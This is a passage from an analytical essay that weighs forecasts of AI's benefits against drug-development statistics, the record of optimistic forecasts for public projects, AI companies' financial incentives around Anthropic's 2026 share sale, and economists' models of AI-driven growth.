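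Investors had been disappointed too. For his book *Science Business* (2006), Gary Pisano of Harvard Business School examined the accounts of publicly traded biotechnology companies from 1975 to 2004. Their revenues grew enormously, but their combined profits stayed close to zero, and without Amgen, the largest company, the industry lost money. He also found no sign that biotechnology firms were much better at developing drugs than the big pharmaceutical companies they were supposed to overtake. The low profits show that the people with the strongest financial reasons to forecast well were wrong for decades. They don't prove that patients gained little, since a company can lose money on a drug that saves lives.

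In 2012, Jack Scannell, a drug-industry analyst, and three colleagues found an even longer decline. The number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of research, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a hundredfold fall over 60 years. They called this Eroom's Law, spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's Law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips. Scannell points out in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that DNA sequencing, drug screening and computational chemistry became vastly cheaper or better during the same period.

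These tools may still have slowed the decline, because developing new drugs was getting harder. Old drugs remain effective and become cheap when their patents expire, so a new drug for blood pressure has to beat good pills that cost almost nothing. Companies therefore turn to diseases that earlier researchers failed to treat. Regulators also demand more evidence than they did in the 1950s, when doctors experimented on patients in ways that would horrify people today.

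The decline stopped around 2010. Yearly US approvals have roughly doubled since then, partly because companies develop more drugs for rare diseases, so each new drug has fewer potential patients. But spending has also grown, and Scannell says in Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that the number of drugs per dollar has been flat. Worldwide, 79 new medicines reached patients in 2025, according to Roland's *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (2026).

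Deloitte's *Measuring the return from pharmaceutical innovation* puts the average cost of developing a drug at 20 large companies at $2.67 billion in 2025, including the cost of failures, up from $2.23 billion a year earlier. The companies' projected return on research was 7.0%, but only 2.9% without drugs related to GLP-1, the gut hormone that the new weight-loss medicines imitate. Biotechnology deserves some credit for these medicines, because researchers found GLP-1 in the early 1980s by cloning the gene for another hormone. But the first such drug didn't reach diabetes patients until 2005, about twenty years later, and the forecasters of 2000 didn't mention obesity.

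Counting approvals per dollar gives every drug equal weight, though most offer small gains and a few change medicine, so it is a poor measure of how much health the research produced. It is better evidence that, for sixty years, cheaper research tools did not quickly lead to many more drugs.

### From a discovery to a treatment

Researchers usually begin with a target, such as a protein that seems to drive a disease. They make a molecule that acts on it and test the molecule in cells and animals, which typically takes three to six years. Then they test it in people. The success rates below come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* and cover 2014 to 2023. The average durations come from a 2021 study by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group.

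| Stage | What researchers or regulators check | Average time | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Safety and dose, usually in a few dozen people | 2.3 years | 47% |
| Phase II | First real evidence that the drug works, in up to a few hundred patients | 3.6 years | 28% |
| Phase III | Benefits and harms compared with a placebo or existing treatment, often in thousands of patients | 3.3 years | 55% |
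| Regulatory review | Whether the evidence justifies approval | 1.3 years | 92% |

Multiplying the success rates gives 6.7%, so about one in 15 drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. The stages take 10.5 years in all, longer than the 7 to 8 years Amodei assumes. The success rate has fallen since 2014, when it was 10.4% according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*, though Roland reports that it has recently been steady. Trials haven't become faster either. In 2025, the median trial took more than 16 months just to enrol its patients, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026).

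More knowledge mainly speeds up the early steps of developing a treatment. Collins and others spent about ten years looking for the gene behind cystic fibrosis, an inherited lung disease, and found it in 1989. By 2010 he thought a good graduate student could do the same work in a few days. But the first drug to correct the faulty protein arrived in 2012 and helped only about 4% of patients. A combination that works for about 90% followed in 2019, about 40 years after the search began. Even if researchers had found the gene instantly, that combination would still have taken about 30 years.

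Knowledge can also help researchers choose better drugs to test. Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials if human genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. This is probably the genome project's most important contribution to drug development, and it could grow. But a higher success rate doesn't by itself shorten trials. If twice as many drugs passed Phase II, twice as many would reach the market, but each could still take ten years.

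Scannell thinks the main obstacle is that laboratory tests predict human results poorly. About 90% of drug projects fail in people, although the drugs presumably worked in mice and cells. He calculates that raising the correlation between a test's results and patients' results by 0.1 can be as useful as screening a hundred times as many molecules. For Alzheimer's and many advanced cancers, nobody has a test that predicts patients' results well, so faster screening mostly produces more candidates that will fail.

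Other delays come from the disease itself. To learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, researchers have to follow patients for about five years, unless an earlier sign, such as lower cholesterol, reliably predicts the result. A rare side effect shows up only after many people have taken the drug.

Very effective drugs shorten trials, as Amodei argues. Imatinib, which blocks the protein that causes chronic myeloid leukaemia, went from its first human trial to US approval in less than three years, between 1998 and 2001. Nearly all the patients in an early trial responded, so researchers didn't need a large study to see the effect.

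### The treatments that did arrive

The genome era produced some real successes. The cost of sequencing DNA fell about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009, and in 2010 Collins predicted that sequencing a whole genome would cost less than $1,000 within three to five years. It did, at about the time he predicted, and the price has since fallen to a few hundred dollars. Doctors can now diagnose many children whose rare diseases would once have gone unexplained.

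Treatments took longer. The dates below run from an early scientific breakthrough to the first approval of a treatment based on it.

| Breakthrough | Treatment | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chromosome in leukaemia patients, 1960 | Imatinib, 2001 | 41 |
| Cystic fibrosis gene, 1989 | Ivacaftor, 2012 | 23 |
| Hepatitis C virus, 1989 | Sofosbuvir, 2013 | 24 |
| First approved human trial of gene therapy, 1990 | Luxturna, for an inherited form of blindness, 2017 | 27 |
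| Protein made in mice from injected mRNA, 1990 | COVID vaccines, 2020 | 30 |
| PCSK9 gene variants in families with very high cholesterol, 2003 | PCSK9 inhibitors, 2015 | 12 |
| CRISPR as a gene-editing tool, 2012 | Casgevy, for sickle cell disease, 2023 | 11 |

Four of these seven treatments took 24 years or more. The starting dates are debatable, and the list includes only successes. The two fastest cases are also the two most recent breakthroughs, which may mean the process is speeding up. But treatments that take longer to develop from discoveries made in the 2000s and 2010s can't appear in the table yet.

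COVID vaccines are the best precedent for rapid progress. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December, so testing and manufacturing took almost all the year. This work went so quickly because governments paid for doses in advance, companies ran steps in parallel, and infections were common enough for trials to produce results soon. Researchers had also spent years learning to stabilise the protein the vaccine uses. A trial for Alzheimer's, which develops over decades, would have only some of these advantages.

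Most of these treatments help small groups. Joyner and Paneth cite an estimate that about 5% of American cancer patients benefited in 2018 from drugs matched to their tumour's genes. Gene therapies can work extremely well, but several cost more than $2 million per patient. Sofosbuvir and related drugs cure over 90% of the people with hepatitis C who take them, in a few months, yet tens of millions still have the disease because they haven't been diagnosed or can't get the drugs.

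Joyner and Paneth, by contrast, were too pessimistic. They found no effect of the genome project on life expectancy, but a cure for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 would hardly change a national average. They also called the effects of the new cystic fibrosis drugs modest, a few months before regulators approved the combination that greatly improved most patients' lives.

### Whether the forecasts were only early

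Collins replied in 2010 that people always overestimate what a new technology will do in the short term and underestimate what it will do in the long term. The following 16 years partly support him. Gene therapy looked like a failure in 2000 and now treats several diseases, and doctors use genetic profiles to guide the care of many more cancer patients than in 2010.

But some forecasts were wrong about the biology. John's treatment required a handful of powerful variants, but there are hundreds of weak ones instead, and more time won't change that. In other cases the benefit came from other research. People with diabetes did get much better drugs, but the most important ones came from hormone research that began before the genome project. Edison was similarly right that cars would replace horses but wrong about his battery.

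Forecasting a benefit too early is also a serious error when the date matters. In *Precision Medicine in 2030*, Denny and Collins (2021) expected genetics to spread through routine care over the following decade. If John's kind of appointment does become normal in 2030, it will have taken 31 years instead of the 11 originally forecast. Someone who used the original date to estimate how many lives would be lost to a one-year delay would have counted two decades of benefits that patients never received.

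Some of the delay was foreseeable. In response to Collins's lecture, the Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention pointed out that there was little investment in the studies needed to supply John's doctor with data. Those studies have to follow large numbers of people for years. Britain didn't begin full recruitment for its 500,000-person UK Biobank until 2007, which was too late to provide such data for a patient in 2010.

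### What cures within ten years would require

A typical drug that enters its first human trial in December 2026 will reach patients in the middle of 2037. For most diseases to have cures by the end of 2036, several things would have to change together:

1. **Far more candidates.** At the 2025 rate, companies would launch about 800 new medicines in ten years, and doctors recognise several thousand diseases. At today's success rate, a disease needs about ten independent candidates in trials for an even chance that one wins approval.
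2. **Better laboratory tests.** For a single candidate to have an even chance instead, it would need to pass each of the four stages about 84% of the time. Phase II, where 28% succeed now, would have to improve most, which means knowing before human trials whether a drug is likely to work.
3. **Much shorter trials.** Cutting the average from 10.5 years to about five would leave time to learn from one failure and try again. For slow diseases, researchers would need early signs that reliably predict whether patients will benefit, and regulators would have to accept them.
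4. **Larger effects.** Most new drugs improve on older ones only slightly, so even a large increase in approvals wouldn't be enough unless many more of the drugs were cures.
5. **Faster delivery.** Factories would have to make the treatments in quantity, and health systems would have to find the patients and pay for their care. Hepatitis C has had a cure for more than ten years, and this step is still unfinished.

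## Forecasts by people who need approval or money

Many of the forecasters in the earlier cases needed approval or money from their audience. Edison wanted investors, General Electric wanted customers for its reactors, and Collins's genome project depended on public money. If people in this position tend to promise too much, others can correct for it only if they know how large the error usually is. Some of the best evidence comes from public works, because the promoters of a railway or a dam normally have to forecast its costs and benefits before a government approves it.

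### Costs and benefits of public projects

In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) studied 2,062 public projects of eight kinds and gave detailed results for 1,603 of them. They could also compare forecast and actual benefits for 786 projects. Few other data sets include this comparison, and most audits of old prediction lists did not make it.

| Type of project | Actual cost ÷ forecast | Actual benefit ÷ forecast |
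|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 |
| Bus rapid transit | 1.41 | 0.42 |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 |
| Tunnels | 1.36 | 0.81 |
| Power plants | 1.36 | 0.94 |
| Buildings | 1.36 | 0.99 |
| Bridges | 1.32 | 0.96 |
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 |

On average, every type of project cost more and produced smaller benefits than forecast. The average benefit shortfall was 6% across all 786 projects, but about two-thirds of those were roads, and the shortfall is 17% if each type counts equally. The largest shortfall, for bus rapid transit, comes from only four projects, so rail's 34% is better evidence that benefit forecasts can be badly wrong. Flyvbjerg and Bester don't give the share of projects whose benefits fell short, but they report that in 80% of projects the benefits did not make up for the cost overrun. They suspect that the full record is worse, because organisations that keep good data probably also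 manage their projects better.

Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, points out that these "benefits" measure only demand in the first year, such as the number of passengers on a new railway. Treating that as the project's whole benefit means assuming that demand never changes and that only users gain. Flyvbjerg and Bester argue that early shortfalls tend to persist. That may be true of railways, but the electric motor took about forty years to transform factories and would have looked like a failure if judged on its first year.

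A shortfall also doesn't mean that a project was a mistake. Suppose planners expect a railway to bring $3 of benefits for every dollar it costs. With the average errors for rail, it brings 3 × 0.66 ÷ 1.40, or $1.41, and is still worth building. If they had expected only $2, it would bring $0.94, which is less than it costs. Välilä's simulations show that such projects can be worthwhile despite large forecast errors.

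### Optimism, misstatement and selection

Promoters' forecasts can be too high even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was writing a school textbook with a team in Israel. He asked the members to write down privately how long the book would take, and they all answered between one and a half and two and a half years. One of them, an expert on school curricula, then recalled that about 40% of the similar teams he had known never finished, and the rest took seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own estimate but hadn't used it. The book took eight years, and schools never used it.

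Other forecasts are dishonest. Flyvbjerg and Bester give the example of two reactors at the V.C. Summer power station in South Carolina. Executives assured investors and regulators that construction was on track when they knew it wasn't. The owners abandoned the reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and the utility's former chief executive went to prison for fraud.

Misstatement is usually harder to prove. The planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed American transit planners who said they had to revise their forecasts repeatedly until their superiors were satisfied. Reason Foundation's *Examining the causes of cost overruns on rail and road projects* reports that Wachs called this "lying with numbers" and the economist John Kain called it "deception".

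A third cause, selection, needs neither optimism nor dishonesty. It is the reason that the most exciting of several honest estimates is usually too high, and a simple case shows by how much. Suppose a government can fund one of three research programmes, each of which would really bring benefits of $100 million. Its analysts are unbiased but imprecise, so each programme has an equal chance of an estimate of $80 million or $120 million. The government picks the highest estimate. All three estimates will be $80 million only one time in eight, so the average estimate for the chosen programme is

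7/8 × 120 + 1/8 × 80 = $115 million.

The government will be disappointed by $15 million on average, even though no analyst was biased. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its example, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a typical error of 1. The best-looking option then appears to be worth 0.85 on average. The disappointment shrinks if one option really is much better than the others. A correction to the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty figures but did not change this result.

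Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average for projects of its kind. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

average + k × (estimate − average), where k = V ÷ (V + E).

V is the variance of the projects' true values, which measures how much they differ, and E is the variance of the errors. Suppose similar programmes bring $100 million on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and a new one has an estimate of $200 million. If the errors also have a standard deviation of $20 million, k is 0.5 and the corrected estimate is $150 million. If the errors have a standard deviation of $40 million, k is 0.2 and the corrected estimate is only $120 million. A very high forecast from a poor method should therefore change people's expectations only a little.

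Forecasts for approved public projects are too optimistic on average, but we can't tell from this how many promoters lied. The transport economists Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau pointed out in 2013 that governments tend to build the projects with the most flattering forecasts, so even honest mistakes will look lopsided among the projects that get built. This weakens Flyvbjerg and Bester's argument that lopsided errors must reflect bias because honest mistakes would go in both directions about equally often.

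AI companies go through a similar selection. People who expect little from AI seldom found AI companies, and investors give the most money to founders whose plans look most valuable. So the leaders of the largest companies would probably be unusually hopeful about AI even if they never exaggerated.

### Promises that create obligations

Harro van Lente, Nik Brown, Mads Borup and other sociologists study how forecasts affect the people who hear them, a field known as the sociology of expectations. In their view, a promise is also a way to attract money and allies. Once funders and partners have accepted it, they expect results, and the promise becomes a set of requirements that researchers must meet. Van Lente calls this a promise-requirement cycle.

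Such a promise can help bring about what it predicts, as the early publicity for electric homes may have done. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. His forecast was accurate partly because the chip industry organised itself around it. From the 1990s the industry published shared plans that set out what each kind of supplier had to achieve, and by when, to keep up that pace. A company that assumed its rivals would meet the schedule had to meet it too.

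AI companies have taken on obligations of this kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion. That is about 12 years of sales at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when the company's revenue was $16.8 billion. The consultancy Bain warns that the industry will need $2 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 to justify its spending on computing, and may fall $800 billion short, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). A company with such commitments can't easily lower its forecasts, because it needs investors and customers to keep believing them.

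Spending on this scale makes forecasts about AI's capabilities more likely to come true, because it pays for the computers that train better models. It does much less to make the predicted benefits come true, because they also depend on later steps that belief in the forecast can't change, such as whether a drug works in patients.

### Correcting a forecast with past cases

The expert on Kahneman's team had the information for a much better forecast. Reference-class forecasting is a procedure for using that kind of information. The forecaster collects similar finished projects, works out how far each one missed its forecast, and adjusts the new forecast to match. Flyvbjerg and Bester recommend it for public investment. Britain's transport department adopted a version in 2004, based on earlier work by Flyvbjerg. Under the department's original figures, the promoter of a railway estimated to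 cost £1 billion had to budget £1.57 billion to have an 80% chance of not overspending.

The method works without anyone having to decide whether a promoter is lying, hopeful or just lucky to have been selected. But promoters who know the size of the correction can inflate their forecasts to cancel it.

For AI, the harder problem is choosing the reference class. If a company promises 100 units of benefit, adjusting for the average error in road forecasts lowers that to 96, and adjusting for the average error in rail forecasts lowers it to 66. Adjusting for the error in the US government's 1972 forecast of nuclear capacity lowers it to between 7 and 12. Solar power would justify raising the figure, since experts underestimated how fast its costs would fall. These cases measure different things, from traffic to generating capacity, and none is obviously the right comparison for a machine that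 does research.

Forecasters can narrow the choice by using a separate reference class for each step, as researchers did for each technology's traits when they studied geothermal costs. The size of the correction then depends on which steps AI can change, and people can debate each step separately. If AI is too new for any reference class, the range of plausible outcomes widens, from less benefit than its leaders promise to perhaps more.

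### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's share sale shows how a company described AI's benefits when money depended on the description. The company wrote in its October 2026 prospectus that it aimed to "bring forth an age of miracles" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). That sentence states an aim and gives no size or date for the benefits. The next month, investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

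Before the filing, Anthropic was reportedly preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market was worth more than $30 trillion a year, about as much as the US economy produces. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, explains that a total addressable market is what a company would earn if it captured its whole market. Anthropic's estimate reportedly counts all the work that AI models could do. It is closer to a forecast of capability than of sales, since it leaves out whether customers would switch, what they would pay and how much business would go to competitors.

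Anthropic's reported sales target is close to $200 billion a year by the end of the decade, less than 1% of the $30 trillion. Uber made a similar claim in 2019, when it put its market at $6 trillion by counting all travel by private car and public transport. In 2024 its customers spent about $163 billion, under 3% of that, even including food deliveries. Uber still became a large and profitable business. One venture capitalist told Nolan that professional investors model a company's income themselves and treat the market figure as a kind of mission statement, while small investors are more likely to take it literally. Voters and ministers who hear that AI will cure most diseases are in much the same position as the small investors.

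Companies that need money don't always promise too much. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Anthropic was aiming for annualized sales of $20 billion to $26 billion by the end of 2026, and by July 2026 the rate had passed $65 billion. But OpenAI had been missing its revenue targets as of June 2026, according to the Fortune commentary. Sales targets also differ from forecasts of cures because they cover only a year or two. Investors can check them every quarter, whereas nobody can check a promise about the 2030s in time to affect the money a company raises on it today.

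### Warnings against commercial interest

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Defenders of the AI companies can cite this as evidence that their leaders also say things that are bad for business. But US law requires companies to disclose serious risks when they sell shares, and doing so protects them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks it plays the danger down.

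Amodei's call for slower AI development, published two months before the share sale, is better evidence of sincerity because no law required it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. He notes that Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic and that the company went ahead with its plans to sell shares. Anthropic's legal structure is another reason to expect mixed motives. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the benefit to humanity.

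Complete sincerity would remove only one of the three causes of bias. A sincere forecaster is unlikely to misstate the benefits on purpose but can still be too optimistic, as Kahneman's team was. Being candid about AI's dangers also doesn't make someone's forecast of cures more accurate, because the warnings and the forecast may both rest on the same belief that AI will soon be extremely powerful.

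Forecasts from people outside the companies are therefore more useful, and many of those people also expect a great deal. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and about two-thirds thought good outcomes from such AI were more likely than bad ones. This suggests that company leaders didn't invent their high hopes to raise money. But the date is 17 years later than the one Hassabis gives for AGI, although AI has advanced quickly since the survey. The researchers were also forecasting what AI would be able to do, and they had no special knowledge of hospitals or drug trials. Most had no shares to sell, but like the founders, they had chosen careers in AI.

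## Economists' projections of growth from AI

Economists have tried to estimate how much richer AI would make people. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel Prize that year, estimated that AI would raise American productivity by a total of less than 1% over ten years. Other economists have built models in which the economy could eventually grow by more than 20% a year. Much of the gap comes from a few inputs that nobody can yet measure well.

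### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the published version of that work, treats the economy as a collection of tasks, some of which AI makes cheaper. By a result called Hulten's theorem, the gain to the whole economy is roughly each task's cost saving times that task's share of output, added up over all tasks. In practice this means multiplying four numbers:

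productivity gain = share of the economy in tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks where using AI pays × saving in labour cost × labour's share of costs.

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, lists Acemoglu's inputs:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066.

Total factor productivity therefore rises by 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The 27% saving is the average from two early experiments, one with professionals doing writing tasks and one with customer-service agents. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, because nobody had a comparable figure for chatbots.

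A year earlier, the Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani had projected that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years. They used a different method, but Acemoglu's formula can produce a similar figure. The table starts from his inputs and replaces them one at a time with those that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel chose in 2024. Each row keeps the changes above it.

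| Input changed | From | To | Productivity gain over ten years | Eventual GDP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Share of them where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 4.3% | 7.2% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 6.4% | 10.7% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% | 11.4% |

GDP rises by more than productivity because higher productivity makes it worth investing in more equipment. In standard growth models, GDP eventually rises by about the productivity gain divided by labour's share of national income, here taken as 60%.

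Changing two of Acemoglu's inputs is enough to reach Goldman's 7%. Aghion and Bunel raised none of his inputs more than threefold, but together their changes multiply his result by ten. Each of their inputs and each of his was defensible in 2024.

### Newer projections with the same formula

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reran Acemoglu's calculation with projected gains from newer models, based on experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers. It multiplied 19.9% of tasks by a productivity increase of 175.1% and a labour share of 57%, which gives a gain of about 20% over ten years. But the formula requires a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. Producing 175% more per hour cuts the labour cost of each unit by 64%, and using that figure gives a gain of about 7%. The calculation also omits the share of those tasks where using AI would be profitable. Including Acemoglu's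 figure of 23% for that share lowers the gain to 1.7%, which is still more than twice his estimate.

The most detailed new projections are in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute. The paper describes three possible American economies at the start of 2030 but does not assign probabilities to them.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
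|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cut in cost where people use AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Total factor productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Of these three scenarios, only the extreme one reaches the 10% growth that Collison put to Amodei. It assumes that AI does 30% of all the work in the economy by January 2030. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks and people used it for 10% of the work in those tasks, or 1.4% of all work. AI's share would therefore have to grow more than twentyfold in three and a half years.

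The extreme result also depends on how readily investors supply machines and data centres. GDP ends up 21% higher if they respond weakly to higher returns and 43% higher if they supply any amount needed at the usual return. The main scenario assumes a response between the two, and the paper says the strength of that response was not measured.

Most people might not benefit from faster growth. In the extreme scenario, total income from work is only 0.5% higher than it would have been without AI, so nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Office workers and professionals as a group earn 31% less. The government could make up their loss with transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, but no country has made transfers that large in response to a new technology.

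The formula also implies that doubling the use of existing AI adds as much to productivity as doubling the number of tasks AI can do. With the mid-2026 figures and the modest scenario's saving, AI adds about 0.25% to productivity. If people used it for all the work it could already affect, it would add about 2.5%. Countries could get that gain without the more powerful AI that the case for speed assumes is necessary, though they would need better AI to approach the extreme scenario.

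### Models that allow explosive growth

Acemoglu's formula can't produce runaway growth, because it describes a single improvement to a fixed list of tasks. In other models, AI can replace workers generally, and the resulting wealth pays for more AI. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as about ten times the normal rate in today's richest economies, or at least 20% a year. They estimate about even odds that it will happen this century.

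In an ordinary economy, people limit how much extra machinery can add. A factory that buys a tenth machine for its nine workers gains little. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines doubles the output, and growth depends on how fast the economy can build them:

growth = share of output invested ÷ machinery needed per unit of yearly output − share of machinery that wears out.

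Suppose an economy invests 30% of its output, needs $3.50 of machinery to produce $1 a year, and loses 5% of its machinery each year. It grows by 0.30 ÷ 3.5 − 0.05, or 3.6% a year. If better chips and software halve the machinery it needs to $1.75, growth rises to 12.1%. Growth keeps rising as long as AI keeps getting cheaper.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) turns this idea into a detailed simulation that anyone can run online. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress. Its model works in a loop:

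1. Investment pays for chips, data centres and research into hardware and software.
2. These increase "effective compute", the amount of computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
3. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks and run more digital workers on each.
4. The economy produces more, and some of the extra output goes back into AI.

GATE includes some constraints that slow growth, such as the cost of expanding factories quickly and limits on energy. But it assumes that a single benevolent planner chooses all investment to maximise people's consumption over time. In the standard version the planner knows the future, though an optional setting makes the planner uncertain about AI, which should slow investment. Real investors may build too little because they doubt the returns, or too much during a boom. The model also leaves out shortages of training data and assumes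 that no new kinds of work appear.

Models differ most on AI's effect on research. *contra acemoglu on ai*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu dismissed this effect in one sentence, although even mild changes in research could double productivity growth. Korinek and colleagues included research and found that it added very little by 2030. In their extreme scenario, the stock of useful ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. Their model assigns research a fixed share of GDP, so a richer economy spends more on it, but ideas get harder to find and the gains take decades to build up. The model includes nothing like Amodei's millions of virtual biologists, and the economists call their result a likely lower bound.

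### The bottleneck objection

Tasks that AI can't do may limit how much the whole economy gains from the tasks it can do, just as a restaurant with a robot that chops vegetables instantly still has to wait for the oven. The limit depends on how easily people can substitute one task for another. Korinek and colleagues assume this is fairly hard, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, though published estimates range from below one to above one.

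With that elasticity, suppose AI makes a share *s* of all work *z* times cheaper, and workers move freely to the rest. Output is then multiplied by

1 ÷ (*s* ÷ √*z* + 1 − *s*)².

| Share of work that AI does | Ten times cheaper | A hundred times cheaper | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 28 | 100 |

If AI did half of all work for free, output would quadruple, but making AI better at that half would then add nothing more. Nearly all spending would go to the other half, much as haircuts and nursing have become expensive compared with televisions.

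Bottlenecks limit the total gain from AI more than its speed. An economy that quadrupled in ten years would grow by about 15% a year, so bottlenecks don't rule out a decade of 10% growth if AI quickly takes over half of all work. They make such growth implausible if AI is confined to 20% of work. In the United States, 62% of workers are in the management, professional, sales and office jobs that Korinek and colleagues count as cognitive. Automating much more than that share would require capable robots, which their scenarios leave out.

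Economists haven't settled whether bottlenecks will always hold growth back. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts recent work by Charles Jones with a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues. In Jones's work, "weak links" limit growth even when AI automates research, while in Davidson's model, growth can still become explosive if AI takes over tasks fast enough, because the bottlenecks keep disappearing. Jones and one of Davidson's co-authors, Anton Korinek, then wrote the Anthropic scenarios together.

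### What forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked several groups to forecast US economic growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median economist, AI company employee, AI policy researcher, expert forecaster and member of the public all expected growth of about 2.5% a year. Typical official and private forecasts for the medium run were 2.0%. Some AI company chief executives talk of growth several times faster than their median employee expected.

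The respondents took the prospect of major AI progress seriously. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, reports that economists gave a 47% chance to "moderate" progress by 2030, in which AI can do almost any five-day software job, and a 14% chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks and can run a company as well as a good chief executive. Even in the rapid case, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year, and their 80% range for 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

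Growth of 3.5% would still be a large benefit and would make the economy of 2050 about 25% bigger than growth of 2.5% would. Economists who expected no more than this pointed to slow adoption, an ageing population and the years it takes to build power plants. They also noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. This record is a sensible starting point, but a forecaster who relies on it will miss any break with the past, as many economists missed the much smaller speed-up of 1995.

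Other forecasts from 2026 are similarly restrained. Forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) expect American growth of 2.1% to 2.4% a year from 2026 to 2029. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, who expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over three years. That is well above Acemoglu's pace and far below the extreme scenario's. In October, the Financial Times found that 54% of 94 economists expected significant gains in many or nearly all G20 economies within ten years, according to *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Those forecasts can't be checked without a definition of "significant".

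A public bet is easier to score. One side wins if US GDP per person rises by at least 15% from its previous peak in a single year by the end of 2033. According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), the economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, or a probability of about 20%. That is far from negligible, although the odds in one bet are weak evidence of what most people believe.

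### Assumptions that AI has overtaken

The 2023 and 2024 estimates assumed AI much like GPT-4, a chatbot that helped people with short writing or coding tasks. By late 2026, AI agents often finished a day's software work on their own, roughly what the institute's "slow" scenario described for 2030. Acemoglu's estimate that AI can affect 20% of tasks is therefore probably too low. His decision to leave out research is also harder to defend now that AI does some of it.

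His 27% saving still looks reasonable. Korinek and colleagues assume savings of 26% to 36% for mid-2026, based on field trials and leading firms. An estimate from people's conversations with Claude implies a saving of about 80%, but the conversations don't show how long people later spend checking answers or fixing mistakes.

AI models have improved, but economists still don't know how quickly organisations will adopt them, how much physical work will hold back the rest of the economy, or whether new jobs will replace the old ones. The forecasts depend more on the answers to these questions than on what AI can do. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less from different views of how soon such AI would arrive. Someone impressed by AI's advances in 2026 could therefore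 still reasonably expect growth of 3%.

### Benefits that GDP misses

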